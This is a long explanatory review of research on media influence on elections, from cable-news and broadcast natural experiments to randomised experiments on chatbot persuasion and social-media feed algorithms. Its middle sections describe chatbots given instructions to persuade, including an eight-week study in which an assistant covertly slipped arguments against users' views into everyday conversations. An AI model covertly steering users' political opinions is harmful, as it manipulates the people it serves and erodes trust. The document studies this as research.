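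The channel number serves here as an instrumental variable, something that changes exposure but has no other connection with the vote. For each one-position increase in channel number, households watched 0.174 fewer minutes of Fox a week between 2005 and 2008, and the vote share of John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, was 0.027 percentage points lower. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on viewing gives about 0.155 points for each weekly minute of viewing. When Martin and Yurukoglu also adjusted for Fox viewing among local satellite subscribers, the estimate fell to 0.12 points. A typical difference in channel number changed viewing by 2.5 minutes a week, which at that rate would move the Republican share by 0.3 points.

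The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox lower channel numbers in conservative areas. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of this in votes or campaign donations from 1996. They also checked satellite subscribers, who see the same channel numbers nationwide. If local taste explained the pattern, these subscribers would also have watched more Fox where its cable number was low, but the relationship was close to zero. The voting estimate is less certain when comparisons are made only within counties, because the confidence interval is then wide and includes zero.

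An instrument measures the effect only on people whose exposure it changes. Viewers who watch Fox because they happen to come across it may have weaker political loyalties than those who look for it. To estimate the channel's total effect, Martin and Yurukoglu modeled how people choose channels and how their views then change. The model implies that removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the small effects of channel position imply large ones when scaled up to Fox's whole audience.

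The 6.34-point estimate for 2008 depends heavily on the model, which assumes that influence accumulates from year to year and that no viewer reacts against a channel's slant. The model also implies that Fox converted 58 per cent of its initially Democratic viewers in 2000, about twice the highest rate in the earlier study. The 0.3-point effect of a few extra minutes of viewing is therefore much better supported.

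### Television and radio signals

In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared places that could receive it with places that could not. In the paper's survey, 73 per cent of respondents could receive NTV and 61 per cent watched it. The comparison assumes that, among otherwise similar places, reception was unrelated to local politics. This assumption is supported by the 1995 election, in which places with and without NTV in 1999 had voted similarly.

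In the version published in 2011, the three researchers estimated that NTV reduced the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. They also found from individual voters' answers that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after allowing for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. This helps to rule out the explanation that opposition supporters preferred the channel, although viewers could still have differed from non-viewers in how open they were to changing their minds.

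These effects are far larger than those of Fox, probably because voters had weak party loyalties and few other sources of news. Unity was only months old. In the survey, 11 per cent of those who gave a voting intention planned to vote for it, but 28 per cent of those who later reported a vote said they had voted for it. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about politics or used other news sources. A chatbot might similarly have more influence in a new democracy, or in a local race with little news coverage, than in a US presidential election.

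Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, studied how Russian television signals reaching Ukraine affected the country's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Reception varied between villages with distance and terrain. They compared detailed local returns and ran their own survey. Their key assumption was that reception was unrelated to how people would otherwise have voted, after adjusting for other local differences such as distance from the border. They estimated that Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian candidates and parties, mainly by persuading voters rather than by changing who turned out.

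Peisakhin and Rozenas tested the common argument that openly biased media cannot persuade and may even backfire, and found evidence for and against it. The broadcasts had the strongest effect on people who already leaned towards Russia. They had less effect on strongly pro-Western voters and may have pushed some of them the other way. Election returns show only the net result of these shifts. A study of radio in Croatia found a clearer backlash, with more votes for extreme nationalists in villages that could receive Serbian public radio, although it was not aimed at them.

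Signal studies have a statistical weakness that cable studies share to a lesser degree. Neighbouring villages or precincts are far from independent, because reception, religion, language and income all change gradually across a map.

### Twitter's early users

Social media was harder to study this way because anyone with an internet connection could join. Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that chance had affected where Twitter first spread. In March 2007 the company promoted itself at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, and many attendees signed up. After they went home, their friends joined too, and counties with more of these early users still had more Twitter users years later.

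The three economists used the number of festival followers who joined Twitter that month as an instrument for later Twitter use. They adjusted for the number who had joined before the festival, to separate its effect from existing differences between counties that send people to it and those that don't. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They attribute this to the platform's relatively liberal content.

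Counties with more of these early users had not voted differently from others before Twitter existed, and the instrument had little relation to the presidential results of 2008 and 2012. These checks make a long-running trend an unlikely explanation, but they are less useful for ruling out a confounder that first mattered in 2016. Trump repelled many educated urban voters who had previously voted Republican, and these voters may have been more common where early Twitter users lived. The researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, but they could adjust only for those measured in the available data.

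### A shock that reached everyone: the Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, 11 days before the presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress in a letter that the bureau had found new emails that might be relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton. The news reached the whole country within hours, so analysts had no unexposed towns to use for comparison. They could only compare polls from before and after the letter, which measures its effect only if Clinton's support would otherwise have followed the same trend as before.

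Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, noted that Clinton's lead in his polling average fell from 5.9 points to 2.9 in the week after the letter. He thought she would probably have won without the letter, since she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each. He put its effect at one to about four points, and even one point would have been enough to change the result.

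The American Association for Public Opinion Research reached a different view in its review of the 2016 polls, finding that Clinton's support had started to fall on 24 or 25 October, several days before the letter. The letter may have immediately lowered her support by about two points, but her support appeared to recover before election day. The association called the evidence for a meaningful effect on the result mixed at best.

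The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened without the letter. The letter explains most of the later fall if Clinton's slide would otherwise have stopped on 28 October, and much less if it would have continued. Other news also broke that week, including large increases in health insurance premiums. Some of the fall may also reflect discouraged Clinton supporters who stopped answering pollsters. More polls would not settle these questions. People who had already voted by 28 October are a partial comparison group, but early voters differ from those who wait until election day.

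### Publication bias

The published studies probably exaggerate how often researchers can detect media influence, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish and less likely to attract attention. The Fox study shows how fragile a result can be. An earlier draft by DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect. That draft gave every town equal weight regardless of size, kept several hundred towns with doubtful voting data or with Fox in only part of the town, and covered four fewer states.

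They give good reasons for the changes: weighting by votes better represents the average voter, and bad data hide real effects. They also published the comparison between the two versions, which many researchers would not have done. But several choices were reasonable, and the result depended on which one they made. A researcher who chooses after seeing the results may favor the version that shows an effect, even with no intention of misleading anyone. Publishing the analysis plan before the election results come in would reduce this risk.

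Selection also inflates published effects, because a small true effect reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it. In a study as precise as the one on Fox, a true effect of 0.15 points would have to be estimated at about twice that size to be significant. Published estimates from television are the natural starting point for guessing what a chatbot could do, so this inflation can carry over to those guesses.

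### Outages, launches, bans and model updates

AI services produce many sudden changes that might serve as natural experiments, but few so far meet all four conditions that made the television studies work. In those studies, the change was sharp, someone had recorded where it happened, similar places did not have it, and the effect was large enough to detect.

A chatbot outage has an exact start and end, and it happens for technical rather than political reasons, but it is usually too short to change many votes. Suppose a chatbot would move 0.3 per cent of voters at a steady rate over a six-month campaign. A one-day outage would prevent only 1/180 of that shift, or about 170 votes among 10 million voters. An outage on election day might have a larger effect on turnout, if it stopped people from finding their polling place or from getting wrong directions. US voter files could help measure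 this because they record who voted, though not for whom. The researcher would still have to know which voters relied on the service.

Companies often launch AI products in some countries before others. Google, for example, released its chatbot Bard in much of the world in May 2023 but not in the European Union until July. Such delays usually reflect regulation or language, so the countries that wait differ from those that don't. There are also too few countries for a precise comparison. Suppose ten countries hold elections after a launch and ten similar ones hold elections without it, and party support normally swings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.2 points, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 6.3 points. A town-by-town launch, like that of Fox News, would be far more informative.

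National bans last longer than outages. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. They studied work rather than voting, but the quick recovery shows that a ban can be a poor measure of exposure.

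A case in Brazil bears more directly on elections. The Supreme Court blocked the social network X from the end of August 2024 until 8 October, so the first round of the municipal elections, on 6 October, took place without it. A researcher could compare changes in the vote in cities where many people had used X with those in similar cities where few had. This would measure the effect of losing the whole platform, including posts by friends and politicians, but could not isolate the effect of the algorithm that ranks them.

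A ban also changes more than access to the missing service. When Italy switched off analogue television region by region between 2008 and 2012, many viewers moved from news to entertainment channels, so they gained a new source of influence as well as losing an old one. A political ban can also anger people, and that resentment may partly explain any later shift in votes. When Hugo Chávez's government took RCTV, Venezuela's most-watched channel, off the air in 2007, viewers lost their favourite entertainment along with its news.

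A dated model update comes closest to the influence a researcher would want to measure, because the service stays available and only its answers change. In May 2025, for example, an unauthorised change altered the answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot. But an update that reaches every user at once creates the same problem as the Comey letter. Users of other chatbots can serve as a comparison group only if both groups' opinions would have followed the same course without the update. An update that affected only one language would offer a better comparison. If a company corrected its chatbot's voting information in Spanish but changed nothing in English, a researcher could check whether turnout then rose more among Spanish speakers who used it than among comparable English speakers.

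Default settings could serve as an instrument for AI use, as channel numbers did for watching Fox. A phone maker might preinstall one assistant on some models and a different one on others, or a search engine might place AI answers at the top of the page only in some regions. Either would change how much people used a system without removing anyone's access to it. Regional differences in a search page would probably make the better instrument, because buyers choose their phone models, and their income and age may be related to their politics.

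The most promising events are staged releases, in which a company gives a new model or feature to a small share of users and expands it over several weeks. The company's servers record who had which version and when. If the company picks the first users at random, the release is a randomised experiment, and the comparison no longer depends on where people happen to live.

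## Randomised experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Researchers can run their own experiments without waiting for a company to stage a release. They recruit people, randomly choose what a chatbot argues to each of them, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment removes the confounding that affected the comparisons between towns. Large experiments since 2024 show that a chatbot can shift political attitudes within ten minutes when people are paid to discuss politics with it. The effect is much smaller when the chatbot has to bring politics into conversations about other things.

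### Arguing for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and picked the policy issue, or in some US conversations the personal quality, that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

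The table shows the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the standard version of the chatbot, which was allowed to use facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in share who would vote for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 |
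| Poland 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so one chatbot moved people about half as far on average. The US effect was probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among 193 people who did not start with an extreme view.

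In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Some participants did change the candidate they said they would vote for, which partly answers this objection. However, they were asked minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted.

The chatbot was much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. The gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland.

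Accounts differ on what participants knew. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that they were aware the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the researchers told US participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and disclosed the instruction to persuade only afterwards. The persuasion was overt in that the whole conversation was about the candidates, but participants may not have realised that they were talking to an advocate. That could have made the chatbot more effective, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they see a chatbot as politically biased.

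### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average chatbot moved agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

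Larger models were more persuasive, but training made more difference than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign state could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a large AI company.

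Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. It also led to more errors, and the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. An investigator who searches only for false claims could therefore miss a chatbot that persuades people with accurate information.

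The benefit of facts depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on leading models from 2025. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut the estimated effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. These points measure the share of people who support a policy, so they are not directly comparable with points on a scale of agreement.

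Across 19,145 participants and seven models, Claude was generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The first of the two experiments also compared the chatbots with a real campaign video that supported giving in-state college tuition to immigrants who are in the country illegally. The chatbots raised support for the policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. However, the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns, so some of the chatbots' advantage may reflect the extra time.

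Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself contributes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The message still had about 70 per cent of the conversation's effect, so AI-written posts or search summaries might also persuade people who never chat with an AI.

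### From attitudes to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions, which is closer to voting than answering a survey is. They recruited 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots urged some of them to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

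The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Supplying information was one of the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

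These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the second runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. Differences in who responded are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions differ. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. The effect on signing resembles a campaign getting its supporters to vote.

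A survey of attitudes might miss this kind of mobilisation, just as it might miss the effect of a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, because participants could sign on the device in front of them within minutes of the conversation, while voters have to remember and act days or weeks later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers in all these experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested covert persuasion during everyday use of an AI assistant. They built a working assistant with web search and voice features and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After at least four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people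 entered the main experiment in August 2026.

For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the assistant was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view of the policy. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The researchers could therefore compare covert and overt persuasion on the same issue in the same population.

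Suitable moments were rare, even though participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent had seen a mention, but only 44 per cent had received an argument for the side assigned to them.

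Velez and colleagues measured attitudes with three questions about basic income. They also expressed the effects as votes in an imaginary referendum, counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and every other answer as a no.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
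| Change in referendum vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average change in attitude by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who received one, which is still a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation.

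Hiding the purpose does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The researchers had told the assistant either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Participants did not know about the instruction, but the researchers had made sure that the subject came up.

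Some users noticed the covert persuasion about basic income. The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. A company might therefore see little sign of a backlash in its usage figures, at least over eight weeks.

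### How small an effect the field experiment could detect

The estimated covert effect on the referendum vote has a standard error of 1.36 points. Multiplying this by 2.8, as in the earlier comparison of precincts, gives a minimum detectable effect of about 3.8 points. If the true effect was 1 point, the experiment had about an 11 per cent chance of a significant result. The experiment is good evidence against a covert effect of 4 points or more on this issue, but it can't distinguish a 1-point effect from none.

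The attitude questions give a more precise result because they distinguish between degrees of support, but the result is still borderline. It is statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test, while the two-sided confidence interval just includes zero. A one-sided test is reasonable here because the researchers chose the direction of the argument. If attitudes turned into votes at the same rate as after the overt conversation, a change of 0.034 standard deviations would correspond to about 2 points rather than 1.

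Settling the question would require a much larger experiment. Reliably detecting a 1-point effect would take about 37,000 people in the final survey, compared with the 2,566 who took part. It would take about 100,000 people to detect a switch by 6 in every 1,000 users, which could decide the earlier hypothetical contest if half of all voters used the chatbot. Velez and colleagues had to send nearly five million invitations to get their 3,160 participants.

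### Exposure and persuasiveness

These results support the argument that the main limit on AI influence is exposure rather than persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues write that people may be unwilling to hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey, which they call a "critical bottleneck". Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that people outside experiments can often choose whether to talk to a persuasive chatbot.

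If 1 per cent of users had an overt conversation that moved their votes by 21 points, the average effect across all users would be 0.2 points. A better chatbot could not multiply the 21-point effect many times over, but the share of users having such conversations could grow to 10 or 20 per cent. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. People who raise politics tend to be more politically engaged, and their views are usually harder to change.

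Even a small covert effect could exceed a close margin if enough people use the chatbot. In the earlier hypothetical contest with 10 million voters, A won by 40,000 votes. Suppose half the voters use a chatbot that covertly favours A, and half of those users would otherwise vote for B. If 1 per cent of these 2.5 million people switch to A, the margin changes by 50,000 votes, which is more than A's lead. If only 8 per cent of voters use the chatbot, the margin changes by 8,000 votes and A would have won anyway.

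Both calculations assume that the 1-point estimate is right. At the ends of its confidence interval, a chatbot used by half of voters could reduce A's margin by 80,000 votes or increase it by 185,000. The field experiment therefore suggests that covert persuasion of this kind is unlikely to overturn a lead of several points, but it might change the winner of a very close contest. Velez and colleagues accept that effects this small could matter in a close election.

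The estimate may not apply to votes for a candidate. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views about it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Both features should make covert persuasion easier. On their platform, 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3 per cent about immigration and 0.04 per cent about abortion. The covert effect is probably smaller in a presidential race, where even overt conversations moved US voters only slightly. A local race or an obscure ballot measure might be more like basic income.

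Payment probably also increased exposure by encouraging people to talk to the assistant more often. Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. The hidden instruction was also restrained. A company could train its model specifically to persuade or have it raise politics more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people invited enrolled, so participants may respond differently from ordinary users.

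### Persistence and accumulation

Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might use an assistant. Small effects could become important if they last and add up.

Part of the effect of an overt conversation lasts. In the UK experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in US candidate preference persisted for more than a month, but their evidence is weaker because they compared each person's shift immediately after the conversation with the same person's shift at the follow-up, rather than comparing randomly assigned groups. When they compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, about a quarter of the original gap remained, and this remaining gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

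The social media test on Velez and colleagues' platform followed people for longer. Its effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. They had also planned a second survey on basic income four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the initial effect was small, so nobody knows how long that covert effect lasted.

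The combined effect of many conversations depends on how fast each one's effect fades and on whether later conversations work as well as the first. Suppose 40 per cent of an effect remains after a month and the effect keeps fading at the same rate. If every conversation works as well as the first, monthly conversations can build up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times the effect of a single conversation, and weekly ones to about five times. But if people stop responding to arguments they have already heard, the total may never rise much above the effect of one conversation.

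To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of persuasive conversations. In ordinary use, that number depends on what people choose to talk about, and those who often discuss money may be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. Velez and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using conversations from before the experiment to predict which users would offer the most openings. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes did not change more than those of the lowest third. A difference of about one conversation is too small to show much about whether the effects add up.

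Weekly surveys showed no gradual rise in the effect either, but they could easily have missed one. Each weekly estimate had a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations, more than half the size of the final effect.

Some evidence suggests that recent conversations mattered most. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had in the seven days before it. The researchers defined these groups afterwards by what people had talked about, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, covert persuasion in the last days before an election could matter more than months of it earlier.

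A longer experiment would give effects more time to accumulate, but it would be harder to interpret. More people would drop out, and repeated surveys might prompt participants to think about the issue or repeat their earlier answers. The control group would also keep hearing political arguments from other sources, including other chatbots.

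## Randomised experiments on feeds and political advertising

A chatbot can covertly persuade voters only in conversations that touch on politics. Social media feeds offer more opportunities. In a 2023 experiment on the social network X, formerly Twitter, about half the posts in users' feeds were political.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the company's help. It relied on X users being able to choose between two feeds at the time. In the default feed, an algorithm selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to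 stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so random assignment allowed two comparisons. Among 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who did not. Among 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who did not. The table gives the differences, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets; those in the last column are approximate.

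| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points (−3.6 to 1.6) |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points (−3.9 to 2.3) |

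Switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction, but the size of the shift is uncertain. The standard errors of the first two estimates imply minimum detectable effects of about 5.7 and 6.7 points, which are larger than the estimates, so the estimates probably overstate the true effects. An index that combines all the questions on policy and current events is better evidence because it does not depend on selecting the outcomes that moved. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

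Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The opinion shifts seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment did not measure voting, but if the algorithm mainly made Republicans more conservative, it may have changed few votes, although it could still have made some of them more eager to vote.

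### Why switching off changed so little

To find out what the algorithm did, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Several hundred people installed it. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. The sources of posts changed more, with news organisations falling from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent and political activists rising from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

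People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds had a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had never switched. Longstanding users of the algorithm who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same people.

Chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. When it was switched off, the combined index rose by 0.017 standard deviations, with an approximate interval from −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes the fall of about 0.12 that would be expected if switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on. The estimate for switching it off was also the more precise of the two, because that comparison included three times as many people.

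It is less certain that followed accounts explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. Opinions might also persist after people stop seeing the posts that produced them, whether or not they keep following the same accounts.

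An experiment that only switches a system off can miss most of the system's past influence. Suppose an algorithm has moved 1 per cent of its users from candidate B to candidate A over several years, and a tenth of those converts would return to B within two months of losing it. A researcher switches it off for a random half of users and surveys everyone two months later. All the converts who kept the algorithm still support A, compared with nine tenths of those who lost it. Ignoring any new converts, support for A differs between the two halves by 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the true influence. If no converts returned to B, the experiment would measure no difference.

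Researchers would do better to estimate how an election would have turned out without the system by starting with people who have not yet used it, for example by releasing it in stages to randomly chosen users. Switching the system off for existing users is more informative when its influence fades quickly, as it did for the slanted assistant that argued about social media.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

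During the 2020 US election, outside academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, jointly ran several of the best-known experiments on feeds. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) puts the samples at about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and people spent much less time on them. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports no significant change in polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation.

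Two other changes to Facebook's feed gave similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably change their political opinions. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

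These results conflict with those from X less than they seem to. Both sets of experiments found no effect on feelings about the parties, and both found little effect from switching the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that Facebook users, too, may have kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. This is plausible, but nobody tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, and Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may have had less political effect than X's in 2023.

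Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the Meta project, suggest other explanations in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023): a few months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for years, and people have other sources of information. People who moved to a chronological feed on Instagram or Facebook spent some of the time they saved on other platforms, which is some evidence for the last explanation. Their friends also kept the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm could still affect which posts those friends shared.

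Meta also changed the comparison group while the chronological feed experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with more than half of the experiment. The original study had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so temporary measures may explain a good part of that gap.

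This criticism weakens the finding about content more than it weakens the null results on attitudes. The emergency changes probably made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, and attitudes still did not change. But the experiment tested an unusual version of the algorithm, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are studying it. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The X experiment avoided that problem, but it had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed, which about 85 per cent said they had.

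A more drastic experiment paid people to leave the platforms. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that six weeks without Facebook may have reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, said the effect, if real, would be large enough to matter in a close election, according to PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*. People who leave the platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, while people given a chronological feed still see them. If leaving had an effect and the chronological feed had none, that would fit the explanation from X, but one borderline result is weak evidence for it.

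### Removing political advertisements

Researchers can withhold advertisements more easily than they can undo an algorithm's past choices. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The samples were 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on how people rated the candidates, whether they voted or any other measured outcome.

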